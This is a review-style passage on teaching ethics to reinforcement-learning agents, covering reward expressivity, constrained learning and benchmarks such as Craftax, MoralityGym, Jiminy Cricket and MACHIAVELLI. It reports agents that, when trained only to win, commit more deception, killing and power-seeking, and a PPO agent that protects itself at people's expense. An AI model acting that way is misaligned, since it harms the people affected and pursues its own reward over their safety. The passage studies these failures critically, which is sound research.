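This seems sensible, since utilitarian advice is only as reliable as the predictions behind it. However, someone also has to set the reliabilities, and separate credences for each action can produce strange results. In one of Szabo and Modgil's examples, both theories prefer saving the insulin, one by 1 to 0 and the other by 4 to 3. The adjusted totals are 2.2 for the insulin and 2.61 for the patient, so the robot saves the patient against the advice of both theories. They compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault.

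But the reversal depends on an arbitrary zero point. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores doesn't change its preferences, but it changes the totals to 1 and 0, so the robot saves the insulin.

### Theories as ready-made rewards

The experiments also rely on someone having turned each theory into numbers. Ecoffet and Lehman represent deontology as a short list of penalties, in which pushing a man to his death is four times as bad as diverting a trolley towards two people. Many deontologists would say that pushing him is forbidden, whatever the numbers. Giving a theory a fair share of the vote doesn't help if the scores misrepresent it.

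Ecoffet and Lehman accept that realistic ethical rewards are themselves hard to write, and expect them to need programs that can recognise bodily harm, people's emotional reactions and broken laws. For theories that only rank actions, they point to the Borda count, which scores each action by how many others the theory ranks below it. This avoids inventing penalties, but it treats a trivial preference and a grave one alike if the actions compared are the same number of places apart in the ranking. Kolker and colleagues instead let each theory judge outcomes in its own terms, so deontology can use a list of duties while utilitarianism uses numbers.

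Language models might supply judgements that nobody has written down as scores. *MoralReason* (2025) describes training them on 680 ambiguous scenarios, with examples of utilitarian, deontological and virtue-based reasoning about each. The reward depends on both the decision and the reasoning, and the aim is for the model to apply a chosen theory to new cases. Such a model could identify the route a utilitarian would choose for a hospital robot, but variance voting would also require a measure of how much better that route was, which a verdict alone doesn't provide.

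## Can a single number express a moral requirement?

Variance voting puts every theory's view on a numerical scale, and ordinary reinforcement learning does the same with everything an agent is meant to pursue. Defenders of reinforcement learning appeal to the reward hypothesis, which holds that any goal can be well understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts this has to rule out goals that can't be compared or that share no common measure, and many people think some moral goals are like that.

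*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes a strong version of the hypothesis from the computer scientist David Silver and three colleagues, who had written that one reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time, and attitudes to risk. Builders who put ethics into the reward need something similar to be true of moral requirements, but those who prefer priorities or constraints think it often isn't.

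### What a reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked which tasks a designer can convey with a Markov reward, one that depends on the current step but not on earlier ones. In one version, they define a task as a set of acceptable policies, and a reward expresses the task if those policies, and no others, are optimal. In a gridworld, no Markov reward expresses the task "always move in the same direction", where the acceptable policies are to go always up, always down, always left or always right.

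A fairness rule for the hospital robot shows why. Suppose the robot makes two deliveries a night, each past ward A or ward B, and should disturb each ward once, in either order. Its state records which delivery it is making but not which ward it has already passed. The designer can set four rewards: *a* and *b* for passing A and B on the first delivery, and *c* and *d* for passing them on the second. The two fair policies earn *a* + *d* and *b* + *c*, and the two unfair ones earn *a* + *c* and *b* + *d*. Both pairs have the same total, so if both fair policies are optimal, both unfair ones must be too.

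The designer could insist on one order, A and then B, which a reward can easily express. Or the state could include which ward the robot passed first, so the second reward can depend on it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that enlarging the state this way resolves a counterexample of the same type. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar case in which Markov rewards fail but reward machines succeed. A reward machine tracks past events with an automaton, as restraining bolts do.

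Abel and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small worlds, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies were less alike. Random sets of policies aren't moral requirements, so these results don't show how often moral requirements lack a suitable reward. The algorithm also needs a full description of the environment. A task may have a suitable reward in each of two hospitals but no single reward that works in both.

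### Ranking the second-best

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just to pick out the best, because an agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best one. They proved that, by this standard, a single Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, it cannot express strict priorities, limits, or the rule of judging a policy by its worst objective. They compare the theorem to one by the economist John Harsanyi, who showed that under certain assumptions a society's utility has to be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

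This is compatible with the proof that a computed ethical weight can make an ordinary learner put ethics first, because the weight makes the ethical policy optimal without ranking all the others correctly. With a penalty of 4 for waking a patient, the hospital robot's long route is worth 5 and its short route through the ward is worth 4. If the robot hasn't yet learnt the long route properly and wanders for 8 steps without disturbing anyone, that is worth 2. The reward therefore ranks the short route above wandering, although a hospital that put sleep first would prefer the wandering.

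A larger penalty corrects the ranking of these two policies, but not of every pair. With a penalty of 1,000, a robot that takes the long route and wakes a patient once in 1,000 nights still has a value of about 4, twice that of the robot that wanders and wakes nobody. Skalse and Abate concede that a designer who only needs one particular policy to be optimal can always find a reward that makes it optimal, as long as the policy assigns one fixed action to each state. Their result therefore matters most when training is likely to stop before it reaches the optimal policy.

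They also proved Silver and his colleagues wrong about risk, at least for Markov rewards. A cautious designer might prefer a sure 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. But if the discount factor is 0.5 or more, no second Markov reward can produce a return that is a risk-averse version of the first reward's return across every possible sequence of events. A designer can sometimes find such a reward for one particular environment, but would have to know that environment in detail. The same limits apply to duties about what an agent *could* do, such as always being able to return to where it started.

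### When any risk is too much

If a hospital does want a strict priority, it is worth asking what it has to believe. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, answer with axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences between gambles. They start from the classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of a single number:

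- completeness: they can compare any two gambles;
- transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C;
- independence: mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better;
- continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Shakerinava and colleagues then add an axiom called Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it, however small, makes a gamble worse than every safe alternative. Suppose that outcome is the robot crushing a patient. An on-time delivery is better than a late one, and a late one is better than a crushed patient. Continuity implies that some gamble between on-time delivery and crushing a patient is exactly as good as a guaranteed late delivery. Safety First rules this out, so one number is no longer enough. The agent needs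 both the probability of avoiding the disaster and, only to break ties, the expected reward if it does avoid it.

To extend this to many steps, they assume memorylessness, meaning that past events don't change preferences about what comes next. They prove that a finite task of this kind, with discounting, always has a fixed policy that is best from every starting state and never needs to act at random. Ordinary MDPs have the same property.

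Like any fixed ranking, this one makes the robot extremely cautious. Shakerinava and colleagues say that strict priorities suit only objectives that can't be traded off, which may be uncommon in practice, and that a simpler reward may be enough for a known, fixed environment. Memorylessness also rules out allowances, such as a hospital tolerating one woken patient a night but not two, because the first disturbance changes how bad the next one is.

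### Limits on the average

Most moral requirements in a hospital are probably less absolute than this, so a weighted sum may look good enough. But it can miss reasonable compromises. Suppose the robot has three routes with these returns:

| Route | Task return | Patients woken |
|---|---|---|
| Through the ward | 10 | 4 |
| Past the ward door | 5 | 2 |
| Round the ward | 2 | 0 |

If the agent loses *w* points for each patient it wakes, going past the door is worth 5 − 2*w* points. This beats going round the ward only if *w* is below 1.5, and beats going through only if *w* is above 2.5. The route lies off the convex hull, because no value of *w* makes it the best of the three, even though neither alternative is better on both counts.

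A robot that tossed a coin each night between the other two routes would average 6 points and two woken patients, which beats the door route. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) explains that if policies may act at random, weighted sums can find every policy that no other beats on all objectives at once. If policies must be deterministic, weighted sums miss some of them. Even with random policies, the weight gives the robot no reason to toss the coin, because at *w* = 2, going through, going round and every mixture of the two are worth 2 points.

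A constrained MDP gives the agent a limit instead of a weight. The agent maximises its expected task return while keeping an expected cost at or below a number *d*. If the hospital allows an average of one woken patient a night, the agent does best by going through the ward on one night in four and round it on the rest, which earns an average of 4 points. Such a task may require random choices, and the best fixed policy may depend on where the agent starts. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which no weighted sum of rewards leads to the best constrained policy. The paper's solution adds the current penalty weights to the state, so the agent can change its behaviour as the weights change.

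Those weights come from the Lagrangian method, the usual way to train an agent under a constraint. The program raises a penalty when the agent exceeds the limit on average and lowers it when the agent falls below. The designer chooses only the limit, which is easier to discuss with a ward sister than a number of points.

But the limit applies to the average, so the robot satisfies it by waking four patients every fourth night. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that a bound on total expected cost does not guarantee safety in each state the agent passes through.

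### Good on average, or good every time

An agent that breaks a norm once in each of ten episodes averages one violation per episode. An agent that breaks it ten times in one episode and never in the other nine has the same average, but only the first agent keeps to a limit of one violation per episode.

The score reflects the difference between the two agents only if the designer applies the limit at the right stage. Suppose an agent earns 1 point for staying within the limit and 0 otherwise. If the designer averages the violations across episodes and then scores the average, both agents get 1. If the designer scores each episode and then averages the scores, the first agent gets 1 and the second gets 0.9. Researchers call these methods scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns, respectively. The two methods always agree when the score is a weighted sum, because the average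 of a sum equals the sum of the averages. They can differ only for other scoring rules, such as limits.

*An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of choosing a medical treatment, where each patient cares about their own result, not the average. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) describes a further option, applying the rule at every step. That suits combinations that are dangerous the moment they occur.

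When agents are judged by episode, the result depends on how many violations the norm allows per episode, and someone has to decide that limit. If the norm allowed none, the second agent would comply in nine episodes, while the first, which spreads its violations out, would comply in none.

### The Craftax experiments

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested how much this matters in practice. They used Craftax, a survival game in which an agent gathers resources, makes better tools and fights off monsters in worlds that change from game to game. They set three dilemmas:

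- No Killing: the agent may not kill harmless creatures, which are easy food, but can farm plants instead.
- Sustainability: the agent may not harvest more than 8 units of wood in an episode.
- Proportional Force: the agent may not kill a hostile creature that is more than 5 tiles away.

The experiments tested four methods of teaching these norms. The first subtracts 10 points for each violation and, in some versions, ends the episode after the first or fourth violation. The second uses a weighted sum of the game reward and the ethical penalty, with five different weights. The third is the Lagrangian method, with four limits on the average. The fourth applies a limit within each episode. The agent's game score counts almost in full while the agent stays within the limit and almost not at all once it goes over, and every violation also subtracts a small amount. With a limit of one and a game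 score of 34, the first kill subtracts about 1 point and the second about 35.

All the agents used PPO with the same network, and each of the 183 training runs lasted a billion steps. Singh and colleagues then tested every agent in the same version of the game, with no penalties or early endings, and counted every violation.

On averages they could not tell the methods apart. In No Killing, an agent with no ethical training scored 37 and killed a harmless creature in 95% of episodes. Getting the killing close to zero cost every method between 5 and 6 points. This is what the theory predicts, since some weighted sum can match any average trade-off on the frontier. The differences appeared when they compared agents with similar scores episode by episode:

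| Method | Average score | Episodes with more than one kill | Kills per episode in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of one in each episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Weighted sum, ethical weight 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The table exaggerates the fault of the weighted sum because its weighted agent had the higher score, and on this frontier a higher score comes with more killing. Singh and colleagues instead describe the comparison as generous to the weighted sum because of that higher score. A weighted agent that scored 32.9 averaged only 1.18 kills in its worst tenth. One that scored 34.2 would probably fall between that agent and the one in the table.

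Comparing the per-episode and Lagrangian agents is fairer, but the gap between them is much smaller, and the per-episode agent isn't better in every respect. It killed at least one creature in 56% of episodes, compared with 48% for the Lagrangian agent. Someone who thinks killing harmless creatures is simply wrong should prefer the Lagrangian agent. The per-episode agent did what its designers asked, which was to count a single kill as almost nothing.

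The difference was larger in Sustainability. At similar scores, the per-episode agent averaged 1.14 violations in its worst tenth of episodes, compared with 3.73 for the Lagrangian agent. It exceeded one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. However, one of the training runs collapsed, and an agent with a strong ethical weight had the best averages in Sustainability. Proportional Force was not a useful test, because even the agent with no ethical training hardly ever attacked from a distance.

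Each setting had only three training runs, all in one game. The per-episode method is also exact only without discounting, but the main runs used a discount factor of 0.99. Singh and colleagues estimate that the resulting bias is up to 3 or 4 points, which is larger than the score differences between the agents in the table.

### One number with a memory

The per-episode agent also learnt from one number per step, so these results don't show that a single number is inadequate. Its reward at each step was the change in the episode's overall value since the step before, so the rewards added up to that value by the end. This was possible because the agent received a running total of score and violations along with its view of the game.

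Giving agents the running total wasn't enough by itself, because the reward has to use it too. When Singh and colleagues gave the total to agents trained on a weighted sum, the agents' worst episodes were about as bad as those of weighted agents with similar scores that didn't have it. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) similarly proves that penalties in the reward can enforce limits, including limits on rare bad outcomes, if the state tracks the cost so far.

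A single number can express "no more than one violation per episode" if it can depend on what has already happened. A fixed penalty for each violation can't express this rule, because the second violation gets the same penalty as the first. Safety First is harder to express because no finite amount of anything else may outweigh safety, and letting the number depend on more of the past doesn't help with that.

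### MoralityGym

Rosen and colleagues built MoralityGym to test agents directly on ranked norms. It contains 98 gridworld dilemmas with trolleys, levers, people, animals and robots. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal, loses 100 if it comes to harm, and receives a small penalty for each step. MoralityGym penalizes moral violations separately, and a researcher can use that penalty in training or ignore it.

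In one scenario a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever so that the trolley kills three others, or push one person in front of it, which saves the five. Suppose the norm against personally harming someone ranks above the norm of minimising harm. Each norm gives a score between 0 and 1. The lowest norm has a weight of 1, and each higher norm's weight is the sum of all the weights below it plus 1, divided by 0.01. With two norms that makes the higher weight (1 + 1) / 0.01 = 200. The overall score is the weighted average:

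| Action | Deaths | No personal harm | Minimise harm | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push one person | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.004 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.997 |
| Do nothing | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.995 |

The ranking is as intended, but two deaths make a difference of only 0.002, so a high score is very little evidence that an agent follows the lower norm. The score also approximates a strict priority with a weighted sum, and the approximation fails when violations of the higher norm are rare enough. An agent that pulls the lever but pushes someone once in 1,000 episodes scores higher than one that always does nothing, although it should score lower under a strict ranking.

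The researchers tested five agents. Plain PPO learnt from the task reward alone, and shaped PPO from the task reward minus 50 times the moral cost. Two others treated the moral cost as a constraint: PPO with the Lagrangian method, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each update so as to respect the limit. The fifth moved at random. The averages below cover the 14 combinations of scenario and norm ranking that they report, and the last column is a scenario in which the agent can also sacrifice itself:

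| Agent | Average | Lowest to highest | Self-sacrifice scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaped PPO | 0.91 | 0.786–0.996 | 0.996 |
| CPO | 0.74 | 0.470–0.906 | 0.849 |
| Random | 0.45 | 0.051–0.955 | 0.955 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 0.25 | 0.019–0.764 | 0.625 |
| Plain PPO | 0.23 | 0.019–0.520 | 0.192 |

Shaped PPO came first in all 14 scenarios. In the scenario where it scored 0.996 and plain PPO scored 0.192, the random agent scored 0.955, probably because an agent that wanders about seldom pushes anyone. Shaped PPO's high score there is therefore weak evidence for shaping, and plain PPO's low score is the result that needs explaining. Across the self-sacrifice scenarios, plain PPO tended to protect itself at the expense of people, which is unsurprising because it loses 100 points for being hit and none for a human death.

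In what Rosen and colleagues call "expert" shaping, the moral cost in the reward uses the same norms and weights as the final score. This gave the agent the unusual advantage of training on something very close to the measure used to test it. The result is good evidence that a single reward can express a ranking of norms if the designer already has the right numbers, but it is no evidence that a designer could find those numbers for a hospital, which has no published scoring rule.

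This result is weaker still as evidence against constraints. CPO and Lagrangian PPO received the same moral cost, but with a limit of zero. No policy can meet that limit in a dilemma where somebody dies whatever the agent does. Their implementations also came from a different software library, with different settings. And because the score averages over episodes, it would miss the kind of failure Singh and colleagues were looking for.

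### Why such comparisons are rare

Few studies put several ethical methods through the same test. Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally compared their agents with ones that had no ethics, because teams seldom used the same test settings. Beating an agent that was not given a norm is easy, and it doesn't show whether a penalty, a priority or a constraint would have worked best. Fair resource sharing was the only family of tests that multiple teams had adopted. Several other tests, such as gridworlds with forbidden squares, seemed to the reviewers hard to distinguish from ordinary safety problems.

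The methods also require different inputs from their designers. One uses demonstrations, another a list of norms and a third a set of weights, so a common test has to supply all three without favouring any method. MoralityGym and the Craftax dilemmas are a start, since both teams have released their code, but each scores agents by the kind of requirement its builders had in mind.

A better experiment would give several designers the norms in plain words but withhold the scoring formula. Each designer would build a shaped reward, a constraint and a priority. The organisers would compare the agents at equal task scores, over many training runs, and report the worst episodes as well as the average. They would then change the task reward, for example by doubling the hospital's penalty for each step, and retrain the agents without letting the designers change the ethical part. If the shaped agents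 still followed the norms as well as the others, convenience would be the only remaining argument for priorities and constraints. The experiment could also include an agent with a running total and a plain penalty for exceeding the limit, which the theory suggests should do about as well as the more complex per-episode method.

The hospital has to choose which requirement to test for, because no experiment can determine that. It has to decide whether waking four patients on one night is worse than waking one patient on each of four nights, and whether a faster delivery ever justifies either.

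## What changes when a neural network replaces the table?

After a hospital decides what its robot must do, the robot still has to learn to do it. If the robot's environment has few enough states to list, tabular Q-learning will eventually find the best policy for its rewards, provided a few conditions hold. A neural network can handle written notes, camera images and environments with too many states to list, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best policy. That guarantee matters because several proofs in machine ethics are useful only if the agent reaches the best policy.

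### When a table converges

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual conditions. The MDP must be finite and discounted, with bounded rewards. The agent must try every action in every state infinitely often. The learning rates for each table entry must sum to infinity, while their squares sum to a finite number.

The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet the last condition. Their sum grows without limit, so the agent can correct any starting error, and they shrink fast enough for chance variations to average out. The hospital robot's fixed rate of 0.5 doesn't meet the condition, but this did no harm earlier because each route gave the same rewards on every trip. If a patient woke on only some trips and the robot lost points on those trips, its estimate would keep jumping towards the latest result.

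Proofs in this area are easy to get wrong. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, cites a published result on a related algorithm that turned out to be entirely wrong. Zhang therefore used Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, to prove that Q-learning converges. This proof assumes that the agent explores with one fixed policy. Most agents in machine ethics change their behaviour as they learn, which the textbook theorem allows as long as they keep trying every action in every state.

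### Why the guarantee fails for a network

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, examine three features that can make learning unstable in combination. The agent uses the same weights for many states, it learns from its own estimates of later states, and it learns from experience that its current policy would not have produced. Tabular Q-learning has the last two features, so the shared weights are what a DQN adds.

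Their simplest example has two states and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The first state leads to the second, and their estimated values are *w* and 2*w*, where *w* is a single learned weight. Suppose *w* starts at 1, with a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate of 0.1. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the error is 0.8 and *w* rises to 1.08. This also raises the estimate for the second state, which raises the next target. If the agent updates only the first state, *w* grows by 8% each time and reaches about 2,200 after 100 updates. In a table, the same updates would leave the second estimate at 2, so the first would never pass 1.8.

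A DQN has all three features. To test how often this combination makes value estimates unrealistic, van Hasselt and colleagues trained many variants on 57 Atari games, with rewards capped so that no true value could exceed 100. When the network calculated its targets from its latest weights, some estimates passed 100 in 61% of runs. They often exceeded a million before returning to a plausible level, but never grew without limit. Using an older copy of the network for the targets, as a standard DQN does, made these errors less common. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the older copy and the memory of past steps make training stable enough in practice, but do not remove the underlying danger.

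DQNs have guarantees too, but these need stronger assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a proof that the error shrinks with the square root of the number of stored steps, so four times as many steps halve it. The proof assumes that some setting of the network's weights gives exactly the true Q-values, which a hospital has no practical way to check.

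Most such proofs also treat the stored steps as independent. Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, found that this was false in several standard test tasks. They proved a guarantee that allows for the dependence, but it requires more data and doesn't cover the way a DQN normally samples its memory. It also limits only the average error, so a robot could meet that limit and still be badly wrong about the one night when a patient is lying on the corridor floor.

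### Which proofs depend on the table

In their ethical embedding theorem, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a suitable weight makes every optimal policy put ethics first. The theorem is about the environment, so it holds for any kind of agent. But to conclude that an agent will learn to behave ethically, we also need to know that it will reach an optimal policy, and only tabular Q-learning guarantees that. The proof that restraining-bolt penalties minimise violations has the same limitation.

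In the public civility game, small errors in a network's value estimates can lead the agent to choose the unethical action. The game's designers set the ethical weight at 0.71, just above the threshold of 0.7. Taking the rubbish to the bin is then worth 0.59 + 0.71 × 2.4 = 2.29, and throwing it safely aside is worth 2.27. A table can learn this difference of 0.02 with enough practice, but a network whose estimates are off by a few hundredths may learn to litter. At a weight of 2, the bin is worth 5.39 and the gap is over 3 points. A designer who uses a network therefore has a reason to set the weight above the minimum needed, although Mayoral-Macau and colleagues found that very large weights reduced their agents' task returns.

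Other results don't depend on the table. The normative supervisor removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, so it can work with a network as well as a table if it identifies the situation correctly. Theorems about what a reward can express, or which properties a voting rule can have at once, don't involve a learner.

### Jiminy Cricket

Replacing the table with a network loses the guarantee but lets the agent use information that no table could hold. Self-organising maps extend a table to continuous measurements such as amounts of energy, but there is no obvious way to match a nurse's written note to a row. Text-based games became the main test of whether agents could learn to act ethically in worlds described in ordinary language.

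*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) uses 25 text adventures from the 1980s game company Infocom. The player reads a description of a scene and types a command, such as "open the door". Together the games have 1,838 locations and nearly 5,000 objects. They often reward bad behaviour. When experts played them through, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral.

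A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' code and labelling the morally relevant events. Each label records whether an event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. An act can count as bad even if the circumstances justify it. When two annotators labelled the same 42 scenarios, they agreed on the broad category every time and on the seriousness 95% of the time.

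The agent combined three networks:

1. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, suggested commands that made sense in the scene.
2. A Q-network read the scene and each suggested command and estimated a Q-value for the pair. An ordinary DQN has one output for each action, which doesn't work when the available actions are sentences that keep changing.
3. A moral classifier, trained on short everyday scenarios, scored how immoral each command sounded when written as a sentence beginning with "I".

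If the classifier's score was above a threshold, the program subtracted 10 from the command's Q-value. The agent chose commands at random, with probabilities that rose steeply with their Q-values, so a penalty of 10 made a command about 22,000 times less likely relative to the others. Hendrycks and colleagues called this an artificial conscience. They compared it with subtracting 0.5 from the reward for each immoral action, and also tested both methods with the games' true labels in place of the classifier. Harm here is the total seriousness of the agent's bad acts towards others in an episode:

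| Agent | Harm per episode | Share of available points |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of suggested commands | 2.75 | 0.9% |
| Q-learning, no moral method | 3.13 | 3.7% |
| Penalty in the reward, classifier | 2.15 | 3.7% |
| Artificial conscience, classifier | 1.90 | 3.6% |
| Penalty in the reward, true labels | 1.26 | 3.6% |
| Artificial conscience, true labels | 0.13 | 3.5% |

The conscience reduced harm by 39% with almost no loss of points. The paper's text reports a 64% reduction and less harm in 23 of the 25 games, but its results show 39% and 22 games. Just over half of the reduction came from two games, and in one of them, *Starcross*, the agents' average score was slightly below zero.

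All the agents earned less than 4% of the available points, so the experiment can't show how many points the conscience would lose an agent that played well. Finishing a game may require some harm, and the experts' routes had an average harm score of 14.12 per episode.

The comparison between the last two rows is more informative because both agents had the same network and perfect moral information. Lowering the Q-values worked far better than changing the reward, but the penalties were 10 and 0.5 respectively, so part of the difference may come from their size. Hendrycks and colleagues also note that the reward penalty has the advantage of being able to take an action's consequences into account. Their classifier's only input was the command, and "I take the lamp" may or may not describe a theft.

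### MACHIAVELLI

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a larger collection with 134 text-based games and more than 572,000 scenes. The agent picks from a list of options, so it no longer needs a language model to suggest commands. The labels cover thirteen kinds of ethical violation, including deception, stealing and killing. They also record how much power the agent gains and whether an action makes other characters worse off.

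The learning agent again used a Q-network that scored each pair of scene and option. Its artificial conscience had separate scores for immorality, harm to others' well-being and power-seeking. During training, the program subtracted a penalty from an option's Q-value for each score that passed its threshold. The designer chose the size of each penalty.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, retrained both versions of this agent on ten of the games. They chose games with many kinds of violation, so their figures may not hold for the whole set. Points are a percentage of those available, and a violation score of 100 is the average for a player that chooses at random:

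| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Q-learning, no moral method | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Q-learning with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

Learning to win made the agent commit many more violations than a random player. The conscience removed most of the excess and lowered the agent's score by only 2 points, but the agent still committed slightly more violations than the random player.

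### Changing a trained agent's choices

The artificial conscience works during training, so changing what it penalises means training the agent again. Mujtaba and colleagues instead adjust the choices of an agent that has already learnt to win. They call this test-time policy shaping:

new probability of an action = (1 − α) × agent's probability + α × classifier's probability

The first probability comes from the agent's Q-values. The second is higher for options that the classifier rates as less likely to involve, say, killing. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the classifier's influence and is unrelated to the learning rate.

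Suppose the hospital robot's Q-values are 8 for the short route and 5 for the long one. The formula that turns Q-values into probabilities gives the short route a 95% probability. If the classifier gives it 5%, the robot takes the short route half the time at α = 0.5 and 23% of the time at α = 0.8. Unlike a filter, this method can't rule the short route out, because the formula and the classifier always give it some probability.

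Mujtaba and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation and each form of power. On average, the classifiers were 88.8% accurate and caught 89.6% of relevant cases. But violations are rare, so most of the warnings were false alarms. The average F1 score, which combines the share of cases caught with the share of warnings that are correct, was only 24.4%. The classifier for killing caught 94% of killings, but its F1 score implies that only about one in nine of the actions it flagged was a killing. False alarms matter less here than in a filter, because the method compares the options within a scene and the agent always has to choose one.

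At α = 0.5, violations fell from 162 to 100 and points from 29.7 to 15.6. At α = 1, where the classifier alone decides, violations fell to 95 and points to 11.9, no more than a random player scored. Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their method steers agents effectively without retraining.

A second experiment casts doubt on how much of this improvement came from the classifiers. The researchers reversed the direction, so that the classifiers favoured violations. The table shows average results for agents steered on one kind of violation at a time:

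| α | Points, steered away from violations | Violations | Points, steered towards violations | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original agent) | 29.7 | 162 | 29.7 | 162 |
| 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 19.3 | 108 |
| 0.4 | 16.7 | 102 | 17.1 | 109 |
| 0.6 | 14.9 | 99 | 15.6 | 110 |
| 0.8 | 13.0 | 96 | 14.4 | 110 |

At α = 0.2, total violations fell by about a third even when the classifiers were encouraging them, so moral guidance can't explain most of the drop. A likely explanation is that mixing in other probabilities made the agent play less consistently, so it pursued its goals less effectively and did less harm as a result.

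The classifiers had a clearer effect on the violation they targeted. At α = 0.8, the score for killing was 74 when the classifier discouraged killing and 144 when it encouraged killing. For deception, the scores were 71 and 159. However, the original agent's results varied widely between games, and the reductions in stealing, spying and trespassing were not statistically significant.

The older conscience looks better on total violations, since it reached 106 while keeping 27.7 points, compared with 19.2 for the shaped agent at α = 0.2. Test-time shaping is better when someone needs to change one kind of behaviour quickly, but that flexibility is also a risk. When Mujtaba and colleagues applied the reversed classifiers to the agent with a conscience, its deception score rose from 98 to 162, higher than that of the agent trained only to win. A hospital that used this method would have to control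 who could change the settings.

### Explaining a network's choice

If a hospital robot wakes a patient, the patient may reasonably ask why. Critics of neural networks object that nobody can answer, because the robot's choice comes from many weights that have no meaning individually.

A table of Q-values doesn't explain much either, but an inspector or a program can go through it and list every situation in which the robot would enter the ward. Nobody can do this for a network that accepts any sentence or image as input. So the greater loss is that inspectors can no longer check the robot's behaviour completely before it is used.

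One reply is to keep the moral part of the system separate. With an artificial conscience, a designer can compare the Q-values before and after the penalty to see whether the conscience changed the choice. Mujtaba and colleagues' separate classifiers also show which kind of violation was flagged. They also built a viewer that displays an agent's path through a game, with violations in red, which makes it easier to find scenes where every option was bad. These tools show where a choice went wrong, but they don't explain why the classifier flagged an action. The warning alone is a poor reason to avoid an action, since eight out of nine warnings about killing are false.

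Another approach is to write the reasons into a program that people can read. Alcaraz describes research that combines formal ethical reasoning with learning so that an agent's decisions are interpretable and morally defensible. This works best when the program filters actions instead of only supplying rewards, because the rule that blocked an action is the reason the robot didn't take it. However, the filter's rules explain only why the robot didn't do something. A patient could learn from them why the robot stayed out of the ward, but not why it chose one permitted corridor over another.

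### Separating the network from the moral method

None of these experiments separates the network's effect on an agent's behavior from the moral method's effect. The Craftax agents all had the same network, so comparing them does not show what a different learner would have done. The choice of learner can matter a great deal, as it did when Neufeld and colleagues taught a DQN and a PPO agent the same norms.

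A better test would use a simulated hospital with few enough states to fit in a table, so that a program can calculate the best policy exactly. Researchers would train tabular Q-learners and DQNs on the same states and task rewards. They would train some agents of each type with no moral method, some with a penalty in the reward, and some with a filter on actions. This gives six groups, and each would need many training runs.

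When a trained agent wakes patients, the exact solution would then show whether the moral method or the learner is at fault. If the best policy also wakes them, the method is at fault, because a perfect learner would do the same. Otherwise, the learner is at fault. The researchers would also have to compare agents that deliver equally well, since a network that learns the task badly may disturb fewer patients simply because it seldom reaches the ward.

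A table can't handle the text games, so for those the researchers would keep the network fixed and add, as a control, a classifier whose scores are shuffled at random among the options. If the shuffled scores reduced violations as much as the real ones, the improvement would have come from disrupting the agent's play. Results from the reversed classifiers suggest that this is close to what happened for total violations at α = 0.2.

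## Does trained moral behaviour carry over to new situations?

A hospital robot that has learnt to keep quiet around sleeping patients may come across a visitor asleep in a corridor chair. If the robot uses a Q-table and has never met this state, the table's entries for it still hold their starting values. A program can detect this and have the robot stop and call a nurse. If the robot uses a neural network, the values for an unfamiliar state look just like those for a familiar one, so a program can't use them to tell that the state is new. The robot may keep quiet as it would around a patient, or it may take no account of the sleeping visitor.

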